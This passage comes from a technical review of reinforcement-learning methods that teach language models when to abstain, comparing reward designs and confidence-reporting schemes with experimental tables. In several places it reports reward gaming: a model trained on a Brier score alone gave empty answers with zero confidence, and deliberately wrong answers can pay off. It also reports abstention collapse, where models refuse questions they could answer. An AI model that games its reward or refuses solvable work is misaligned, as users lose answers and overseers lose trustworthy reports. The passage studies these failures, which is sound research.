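| −0.25 | 0.375 | 46.4 / 46.4 / 7.0 | 60.0 / 33.3 / 6.5 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 / 6.0 / 78.0 | 55.7 / 27.0 / 16.0 |
| 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 / 0.0 / 100.0 | 48.0 / 10.3 / 41.0 |

With four options, a blind guess is right 25% of the time, so guessing earns as much as abstaining when the abstention reward is −0.5. Neither model abstained at that setting. At 0.3, Granite abstained on every question, although at 0 it had answered 21% of them with a selective accuracy of about 71%. Those answers would have earned 0.43 on average, more than the 0.3 for abstaining, so Chow's rule alone doesn't explain why Granite abstained on everything. The test set had only about 100 questions, so the 71% has a margin of error of roughly ±19 points.

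Jha and colleagues suggest that moderate rewards for abstaining reduce errors without a severe loss of accuracy. Before training, Qwen answered 65.4% of questions correctly and 27.3% wrongly when it had the "I don't know" option. Training with a reward of 0 lowered the share of correct answers by about 10 percentage points, and the model made almost as many errors as before. A reward of 0.3 lowered the shares of correct and wrong answers by 17 points each.

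On MATH, Granite wrote "I don't know" on only 0.03% of problems before training, so GRPO had almost no abstentions to reinforce. With a reward of −0.25 for abstaining, it never abstained and solved 66% of the problems, up from 46%. Jha and colleagues then tried supervised training first, with "I don't know" as the target for a random 30% of questions. After reinforcement learning with a reward of −0.5, this model answered 35% correctly and 26% wrongly. They describe this as halving the errors while losing about 10 points of accuracy compared with the untrained model. Compared with the model that solved 66%, its share of correct answers was 31 points lower and its share of wrong answers 8 points lower.

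### KARL: a reward set by the group

A fixed reward does not directly depend on whether the model can answer a particular question. Wei and colleagues tried giving +1 for abstaining on questions that the original model had failed in all 256 attempts, but this slightly increased the number of wrong answers. They suggest that the labels became outdated as the model learned. *KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) updates the labels during training, using the eight responses that GRPO samples for each question. If at least one response is correct, correct answers receive +1, while wrong answers and abstentions both receive −1. If none is correct, abstentions receive +1 and wrong answers −1.

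The Chow threshold for this reward follows from one response's expected reward when the other seven stay the same. Answering earns 2q − 1. Abstaining earns +1 if none of the other seven is correct and −1 otherwise. If the model abstains on this question with probability a, abstaining earns more when

(1 − (1 − a)q)⁷ > q.

For a model that never abstains, the two rewards are equal at a q of about 0.20. If the model already abstains half the time, the threshold is 0.31, and at 90% it is 0.63. The more often a model abstains on a question, the less likely its group is to contain a correct answer, and the more it gains by abstaining again. (This calculation leaves out GRPO's normalisation, which changes the size of each update.)

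KARL's first training stage limits this feedback by using a right-or-wrong reward for half of the questions. Under that reward, a group with no correct answer has no effect on training. The second stage uses the KARL reward for every question. Gao and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 19,200 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. With both stages, the model answered 42.7% of test questions correctly and abstained on 40.6%, compared with 36.0% and 50.0% when they used the KARL reward throughout. When they used only the right-or-wrong reward in the first stage, the model stopped abstaining and never started again. After training on easy questions, it abstained on only 0.5% of test questions, because almost every training group contained a correct answer.

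Gao and colleagues also trained the same models on the same questions with TruthRL's reward, so this is the most direct comparison of the two rewards.

| Model | Reward | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthRL | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | TruthRL | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | KARL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

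KARL gives more correct answers than TruthRL, but also more wrong ones. For Llama, KARL is better as long as a wrong answer counts less than 1.5 times as much as a correct one. For Qwen, the limit is about 0.75, so with equal weights TruthRL scores higher, with 6.8 points to KARL's 2.1. Gao and colleagues nevertheless report a much higher reliability score for KARL on Qwen, 51.3 compared with 26.0. Their score is zero both for a model that always abstains and for one that is always wrong, so it penalises heavy abstention more than subtracting wrong answers from correct ones does.

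### TIAR: the same threshold with a larger gap

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, base the reward for abstaining on p̂, the success rate among a group's attempts, excluding abstentions. Under TruthRL's reward, an attempt earns 2p̂ − 1 on average. They argue that abstaining should earn 1 − 2p̂, the loss it avoids minus the gain it gives up. Abstaining then earns 1 on a question the model always gets wrong and −1 on one it always gets right.

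This reward doesn't move the threshold. The two options are equal when

1 − 2p̂ = 2p̂ − 1,

which again gives p̂ = 0.5. At p̂ = 0.3, attempting earns −0.4. Abstaining earns 0 under TruthRL and 0.4 under the new reward, so the gap between the options doubles from 0.4 to 0.8. Pan and colleagues write that a fixed reward treats all questions as equally difficult, but the average reward for attempting already depends on difficulty. Their formula subtracts that average from zero to get the advantage of abstaining, then uses the result as the reward for abstaining, so it counts difficulty twice.

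Changing the abstention reward can also lower the advantage of correct answers in GRPO. In a group with two correct answers, four wrong ones and two abstentions, TruthRL gives each correct answer an advantage of 1.51. With the new reward, each abstention earns 1/3, which raises the group's mean and lowers that advantage to 1.35. In a test of this version, average accuracy fell by 0.76 points. Pan and colleagues therefore keep TruthRL's rewards and add 1 − 2p̂ to each abstention's advantage after normalisation. In the example, this raises the abstentions' advantage from 0.30 to 0.63 and leaves the correct answers at 1.51. The added term also changes sign at p̂ = 0.5, so the threshold for abstaining stays the same. It multiplies the gap between an abstention's advantage and the average advantage of the answers by 1 + σ, where σ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Since σ can't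 exceed 1, the gap at most doubles.

The measured effect is small. Pan and colleagues trained on 656 CRAG questions, with one run per setting, and tested on AbstentionBench, a collection of data sets that includes unanswerable questions. Llama-3.1-8B detected when to abstain better with TIAR than with TruthRL's reward on 17 of 31 data sets. If the methods were equally good and ties were impossible, TIAR would do at least this well about 36% of the time. Average accuracy was 72.6%, compared with 72.7% without the added term. Adding the term at 0.3 of its full weight made both measures much worse, but adding it at full weight did not, which suggests that results vary considerably between runs.

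### AWA-RL: rewards for search agents

Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, train agents that search Wikipedia before answering. Their method, AWA-RL, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They first estimate each question's success probability, p, with a model trained without an incentive to abstain. Before a further adjustment for the whole batch, abstaining earns

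1 − p^γ,

where γ is a number from 0 to 1 that they call the courage factor. With γ = 1, abstaining earns 1 − p and answering earns p, so the threshold is 0.5, as under TIAR. The gap between the two is again twice as large as with a fixed reward of 0.5.

A smaller γ lowers the threshold, which is the value of p at which p + p^γ = 1. The threshold is 0.38 for γ = 0.5 and 0.25 for γ = 0.2. The expected reward for answering is p, because γ changes only the reward for abstaining and a correct answer still earns 1. Zhang and colleagues instead describe the expected reward for answering as p^γ, which would put the threshold at 0.03 for γ = 0.2.

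For a given γ, the threshold is the same for every question. This holds for any abstention reward that depends only on the current success probability and falls as that probability rises, because it can equal the reward for answering at only one point. The reward's adaptation to difficulty changes only how strongly it favours the better option. With a KL penalty on the gate alone, doubling the gap between the two rewards has the same effect on the best policy as halving β. The threshold can differ between questions only if the reward also depends on something else, such as the fallback's accuracy on each question.

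AWA-RL's estimates of the success probability, p, can also become outdated because they come from an earlier model. Suppose p was 0.2 and training raises the true success probability to 0.6. With γ = 1, abstaining still earns 0.8, so the model maximises its expected reward by abstaining on a question it now usually gets right. The threshold varies between questions, but it is highest for those that were hard for the earlier model.

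The batch adjustment also changes the threshold. It compares the share of abstentions in a batch with the expected share, which is the average of 1 − p^γ. Much like a flexible abstention budget, it lowers the reward when the model abstains more than expected and raises it when the model abstains less. If the expected share is 30%, a reward of 0.4 falls to 0 when the actual share is 50% and rises to 0.7 when it is 15%.

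Zhang and colleagues compared AWA-RL to fixed rewards, using Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on 5,000 examples of searching. The table gives averages over three sets of questions that require several facts, with thresholds calculated before the batch adjustment.

| Abstention reward | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 0.2 | 0.20 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.25 | 0.28 | 50.9% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
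| Fixed, 0.4 | 0.40 | 46.9% | 19.3% | 33.8% |
| AWA-RL, γ = 0.5 | 0.38 | 48.4% | 21.0% | 30.6% |

At similar abstention rates, the differences were at most about two points. They were much larger when the model hadn't first learned from examples how to search. A fixed reward of 0.05 led it to abstain on 99.9% of questions, whereas AWA-RL with γ = 0.2 gave 45.9% correct answers and 24.6% abstentions. The batch adjustment probably explains this, because it lowers the reward as abstentions become more common. AWA-RL could still fail without that initial training. With γ = 1, the model abstained on 36% of questions, but its selective accuracy was 47.5%, lower than the 50% it reached with no reward for abstaining.

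### Abstain-R1: saying what is missing

Some questions can't be answered by any model. *Abstain-R1* (Liang, Zhai and Kang, 2026) gives the example of calculating x² + y when y is never defined. A bare "I don't know" helps little here, because the user could supply y if the model asked for it.

One study trains Qwen2.5-3B on a mixture of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions, labelled so that the grader can distinguish them. On an unanswerable question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also identifies the missing information. A small language model checks that explanation against a reference. On an answerable question, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention −1. Any well-formatted response earns an extra point.

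Under Abstain-R1's reward, the choice to abstain therefore depends mainly on whether the question has an answer, not on whether the model can find it. This encourages guessing on hard questions. The coin problem has an answer, so even a model with a 0.05 chance of solving it should guess, because abstaining earns −1. When a model is unsure whether a question is answerable but would get it right half the time if it is, it should give a bare "I don't know" only if the question is at least 83% likely to be unanswerable. The threshold falls to 60% if the model can also identify what is missing, because Abstain-R1 rewards useful explanations.

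Liang and colleagues report that the model got better at abstaining and explaining while still performing well on answerable questions, and that it was competitive with the much larger DeepSeek-R1 on unanswerable ones. They used DeepSeek-V3 to write the reference explanations for both training and testing, so part of the improvement may come from learning to match its explanations.

### The cost in correct answers

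Most studies that report how many answers were correct find fewer correct answers when a model learns to abstain. The size of the drop depends on which model is used for comparison. Gao and colleagues stress that KARL raised Llama's share of correct answers by 4 points compared with the untrained model, but training with a right-or-wrong reward raised it by 17.6 points. The table compares each model with one that had similar training and almost never abstained.

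| Study and test | Correct, almost never abstaining | Correct, abstaining | Abstention rate | Correct answers lost per 100 extra abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Godin and colleagues, FB15k-237 | 24.8% | 23.5% | 41.5% | 3 |
| Zhang and colleagues, γ = 0.2, search questions | 55.2% | 52.9% | 19.2% | 13 |
| Wei and colleagues, Llama with documents, CRAG | 60.3% | 56.6% | 24.0% | 16 |
| Jha and colleagues, Qwen with reward 0.3, MedMCQA | 60.6% | 48.0% | 41.0% | 31 |
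| Gao and colleagues, Llama, Natural Questions | 56.3% | 42.7% | 40.6% | 33 |

If a model abstained at random, the number of correct answers it lost per 100 abstentions would equal the percentage in the first column of figures. All five models lost fewer, so they had learned something about which questions they would get wrong. The rewards can't be ranked by the last column, because the questions and abstention rates differ.

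The same reward can give very different results. Wei and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with TruthRL's reward on CRAG and let it reason before answering. On Natural Questions, without documents, the model answered 43.8% of questions correctly and abstained on about 25%. Gao and colleagues used the same reward and model, but trained on Natural Questions and had the model answer directly in at most 64 tokens. Their model answered 34.9% correctly and abstained on 53.6%.

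## Is it better to train a confidence report and apply a threshold later?

Training with an abstain action can end in abstention collapse, in which the model abstains on nearly every prompt, including those it can solve. The model learns only from responses it samples, so the less often it answers, the weaker the signal that could make it answer again. Che and colleagues therefore propose removing the action from training. The model answers every training question and also gives a confidence report, c, which is its estimate of the probability that the answer is correct. After training, the system withholds any answer whose c is below the Chow threshold.

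If a model learns to report its confidence, a developer can change the abstention threshold without retraining it, whereas Wei and colleagues had to train a separate model for each abstention reward they tried. Confidence reporting works only if training can make the reports accurate without making the answers worse.

### Scoring a probability

The reward for a report should be highest when c equals q, the true success probability. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property proper. A common example is the Brier score,

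(Y − c)²,

where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better, so the training reward subtracts it.

With q = 0.70, a report of 0.70 has an expected Brier score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. A report of 0.95 scores 0.27 and a report of 0.50 scores 0.25. In general, the expected score is q(1 − q) + (c − q)², so an error in reporting q adds the square of that error. The absolute difference between Y and c isn't a proper score. It averages 0.42 for a report of 0.70 and 0.30 for a report of 1, so training on it would push the model towards claiming certainty.

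The gradient of the expected reward with respect to the report c is 2(q − c). If the report has fallen to 0 while q is 0.70, the gradient is 1.4, so training raises the report again. The reward has to provide this correction over the whole range of reports. In one simulation, Che and colleagues gave every report below a threshold of 0.75 the same score, and the learned confidence settled at 0.7499.

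A confidence report that the model writes as ordinary tokens is less well protected, because the gradient also depends on how likely the model is to write each number. Che and colleagues consider this harmless in practice, since language models usually start out overconfident.

### Why the score needs a correctness reward

The Brier score also affects the answers if the same reward trains them. Suppose the reward is w for a correct answer minus the Brier score. Its expected value is

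wq − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c² = (w − 1)q + 2qc − c².

The gradient with respect to q is w − 1 + 2c. For a calibrated report, c equals q, so with no correctness reward (w = 0) the gradient is 2q − 1, which is negative whenever q is below 0.5. A model that gets a question right 30% of the time can therefore gain reward by getting it wrong more often and lowering its report to match.

| Success probability q | Brier score only (w = 0) | w = 1 | w = 2 |
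|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the first column of rewards, a model that is always wrong and reports 0 earns the same reward as one that is always right and reports 1, and it is much easier to be reliably wrong. *Beyond Binary Rewards* reports that a model trained on the Brier score alone learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, fell from about 63% to zero.

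A weight of w = 1 makes the expected reward q², which rises with accuracy. *Beyond Binary Rewards* uses this weight and proves that, among calibrated answers, the one most likely to be correct earns the most. Che and colleagues require a weight above 1 so that a correct answer earns more than a wrong one even when the model reports a confidence of 0. With w = 1, a correct answer at that report earns 1 − 1 = 0 and a wrong answer also earns 0, so an occasional success brings no extra reward. With w = 2, the correct answer earns 1. For any weight above 1, the gradient w − 1 + 2c is positive whatever confidence c the model reports.

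Not every proper score can replace the Brier score. The logarithmic score penalises a confident mistake without limit, so no fixed correctness reward is always large enough to stop a deliberately wrong answer from paying off. With a weight of 1, a calibrated model earns less than zero whenever q is below about 0.65, so it would earn more by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0. In a toy task from *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution and had to predict the next one. It gave an invalid answer nearly every time when trained with the logarithmic score, but was right 34.4% of the time when trained with the Brier score. This collapse did not occur on HotpotQA, where accuracy was 59.5% with the logarithmic score and 62.1% with the Brier score.

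### Training answers and reports together

Che and colleagues had also trained their first-token gate on a mixture of mostly hard questions, and it collapsed. They tested the composite reward with w = 2 on the same kind of mixture. Four fifths of the questions were ones the model usually got wrong, and the rest were ones it nearly always got right. The threshold was 0.82. Over 8,000 training steps, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's coverage rose from 0.47 to between 0.78 and 0.81 in three runs. Its accuracy rose from 0.43 to 0.69, and its Brier score improved from 0.27 to 0.22. A single run with the 7-billion-parameter model ended with coverage of 0.98, accuracy of 0.94 and a Brier score of 0.05.

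Coverage grew where the gate had closed, so the direction of these results supports the theory. But the correctness reward probably accounts for much of the improvement in the Brier score. If the final accuracy and Brier score cover the same questions, a smaller model that reported its accuracy, 0.69, as its confidence on every question would score 0.69 × 0.31 = 0.21, about the same as its actual score. For the larger model, a constant report would also score about 0.05.

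Che and colleagues also measured the models' confidence with a linear probe instead of having the models state it. The probe computes a weighted sum of a model's internal activations after the model has processed the prompt. Che and colleagues regard the probe as the main limitation at the smaller scale, where it initially accepted only 47% of a group of questions that the model answered correctly more than 90% of the time. Because the probe uses only the prompt, its confidence report for the coin problem would also be the same whether the model then answered 1,013 or 45.

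In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the model writes its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally a confidence score between 0 and 1. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B this way on 20,000 modified HotpotQA questions, some of which lacked the paragraphs needed to answer them. They used GRPO without a KL penalty and without dividing by the group's standard deviation. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of answers with similar confidence. AUROC again measures ranking, and 0.5 is chance level.

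| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Right or wrong, plus a separate 7B classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Fixed abstention reward of 0.5 | 62.1% | 0.61 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| Correctness minus Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

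The composite reward greatly reduced calibration error on HotpotQA with almost no loss of accuracy. The trained model was less successful at telling right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.21, compared with 0.24 for reporting 0.62 on every question. On mathematics problems, the separate classifier ranked answers better, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67. The average error of 0.21 on unfamiliar data is also too large for a developer to compare the confidence reports directly with a stated fallback value.

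The abstention reward looks weak in this table partly because the researchers told that model never to abstain, so that they could get a confidence from it. The figures therefore don't measure how well it chose when to abstain. The researchers argue that an abstention reward teaches a model only whether its chance of success is above or below 0.5, and that a model which abstains on hard questions stops practising them.

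### Leaving the answers alone

A developer can also train a separate component to judge a fixed model's answers. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, 2026) tested both this approach and reinforcement learning on Qwen3-14B, using short factual questions. For a threshold τ, a correct answer earned 1 − τ, a wrong one −τ and "IDK" zero. This is equivalent to giving 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and τ for "IDK".

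They ran four variants of reinforcement learning, three times each, in which the model saw the threshold in its prompt and chose between answering and writing "IDK". Their selector, a second, lightly modified copy of the model, learned from 8,000 graded answers to predict whether an answer was correct. They then used 500 other questions to correct its probabilities, and released only answers whose corrected probability was above the threshold. The table averages the results for thresholds of 0.65 and 0.85, neither of which was used in the reinforcement learning.

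| Method | Average score, TriviaQA | Coverage, TriviaQA | Wrong among answered, TriviaQA | Average score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | −0.141 | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.279 |
| Best reinforcement-learning variant | +0.009 | 27.6% | 22.1% | −0.023 |
| Original model's own confidence, corrected | +0.024 | 20.2% | 23.0% | −0.031 |
| Learned selector | +0.042 | 30.9% | 14.5% | −0.012 |
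| Always abstaining | 0 | 0% | – | 0 |

The selector raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.779 to 0.852 and beat the original model's corrected confidence in all three runs. Terven and colleagues call the reinforcement-learning results inconclusive, but they are referring to differences between the variants, such as comparing eight responses at a time instead of four. All four variants scored much higher than the original model did when told the threshold. On TriviaQA, none matched the simple filter based on the original model's confidence, but on NQ-Open the best variant scored slightly higher.

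The experiment doesn't settle which approach is better in general. The selector learned from 2,000 questions and each reinforcement-learning run from 504, but the selector took less time to train. Its three runs took 1.9 hours in total, and the twelve reinforcement-learning runs took 23.7. The selector responded much more strongly to the threshold, τ. When τ rose from 0.65 to 0.85, the selector's coverage on TriviaQA fell from about 41% to 21%, while coverage for the best reinforcement-learning variant fell by only two percentage points.

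On NQ-Open, the selector did worse than abstaining on everything. At a threshold of 0.85, at most about 15% of its released answers should have been wrong, but 34% were. Strict grading explains part of the excess, because a partial human review found correct answers that the string matcher had rejected. With those grades corrected, the average score was still negative, at −0.004. Terven and colleagues had fitted the selector and its correction only on TriviaQA, so the threshold that worked there was unreliable on NQ-Open.

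### Whether stated confidence tracks correctness

A selector learns directly from graded answers, but the confidence a model states in words may reflect its commitment to an answer more than whether the answer is correct (Kumaran, 2026, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*). Kumaran first asked models to answer a question and rate their confidence, without mentioning abstention. He then showed each model its answer and asked it to either commit to it or replace it with "I don't know".

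Across eight models and four sets of questions, stated confidence predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 in AUROC. For confidence computed from the probabilities of the answer tokens, the average difference was close to zero. In the four models that didn't reason before answering, token probabilities also separated right from wrong answers better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.51 to 0.68.

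The difference of 0.16 proves little by itself. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some level, its confidence will predict abstention very well even if that confidence is purely an estimate of correctness. Kumaran therefore removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could account for. In the models without reasoning, the remainder still predicted whether the model later abstained, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but its median AUROC for correctness was 0.49, which is no better than chance. This test assumes that token probabilities capture most of the model's information about correctness. That is less plausible for models that reason first, whose stated confidence predicted correctness better than token probabilities did in four of the seven cases where Kumaran could compare the two.

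If confidence mostly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer, a threshold on it will reproduce much of the model's abstention behaviour, including its mistakes. But Kumaran didn't train models to report their confidence accurately. *Beyond Binary Rewards* shows that such training can improve written confidence reports. Their AUROC on HotpotQA was 0.69, compared with 0.50 under the right-or-wrong reward. Che and colleagues cite Kumaran's result as a reason for caution, since their own experiments didn't test written confidence.

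### Thresholds with a guarantee

A developer who doesn't trust the reported probabilities can choose the threshold from graded examples instead. Conformal abstention, which Abbasi Yadkori and colleagues applied to language models in 2024, does this with a statistical guarantee. Che and colleagues include it among the designs that avoid abstention collapse, because training doesn't use the threshold.

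In a standard version, a developer has 999 graded prompts and wants at most 5% of all prompts to end in a wrong answer that reaches the user. The developer picks the lowest confidence threshold that releases at most 49 wrong answers on the graded prompts. The limit is 49 because the next prompt could add one more error, and (49 + 1)/1,000 is 5%. If the graded prompts and the next one are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information, the chance of releasing a wrong answer to the next prompt is at most 5%, averaged over possible sets of graded prompts. This holds even if the confidence scores are inaccurate, though poor scores make the system abstain more often.

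Terven and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers all prompts, not just the answered ones. If the system answers only 20% of prompts, a 5% error rate overall allows a quarter of its answers to be wrong. Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure limits the error rate among answered prompts, which is usually what a user cares about. Neither guarantee holds if the kind of prompt changes, for example from TriviaQA to NQ-Open. A 5% target also does not specify the value of the fallback, so a system that meets it may still abstain too often or too rarely under Chow's rule.

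### What an abstain action can still do

A confidence report that comes after the answer can't save any of the answer's tokens, whereas a policy with an abstain action could stop partway through the misread coin problem. The report also takes tokens itself. On HotpotQA, the model trained with the composite reward used 249 tokens per question, compared with 92 for the model trained only to be right. Leaving out the written analysis reduced the 249 tokens to 113 but raised the calibration error from 0.03 to 0.09.

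Unlike Terven and colleagues' selector, the abstain action also needs no second model to check each answer. Choosing it can trigger a fallback immediately, although a program that reads a confidence report can call a fallback too. The action has a more distinctive advantage when the fallback is better at some questions than others. Suppose the fallback is right 90% of the time on history and 30% on arithmetic. A model with a 60% chance of success should then hand over history questions and answer arithmetic ones. If training rewards abstention according to the fallback's actual result on each question, the model can learn this difference. A confidence report of 0.60 contains no information about the fallback, so the developer would have to estimate the fallback's accuracy separately.

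Training with an abstain action does not always collapse. In Che and colleagues' simulations with an error penalty of λ = 1, both approaches matched the best possible rule. At λ = 4.5, the policy with an abstain action answered nothing, while applying a threshold to the confidence report earned at least 94% of the best possible score. The case for the report is therefore strongest when errors are heavily penalised and the training questions are hard.

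However, saving tokens doesn't require training an abstain action. Davidov and colleagues' value probe reports confidence during the answer instead of after it, and their system also applies the threshold outside training. They train the probe with a logarithmic score, as Terven and colleagues do with their selector. That score is safe here because the model's weights stay fixed, so training the probe can't improve the score by making the answers worse.
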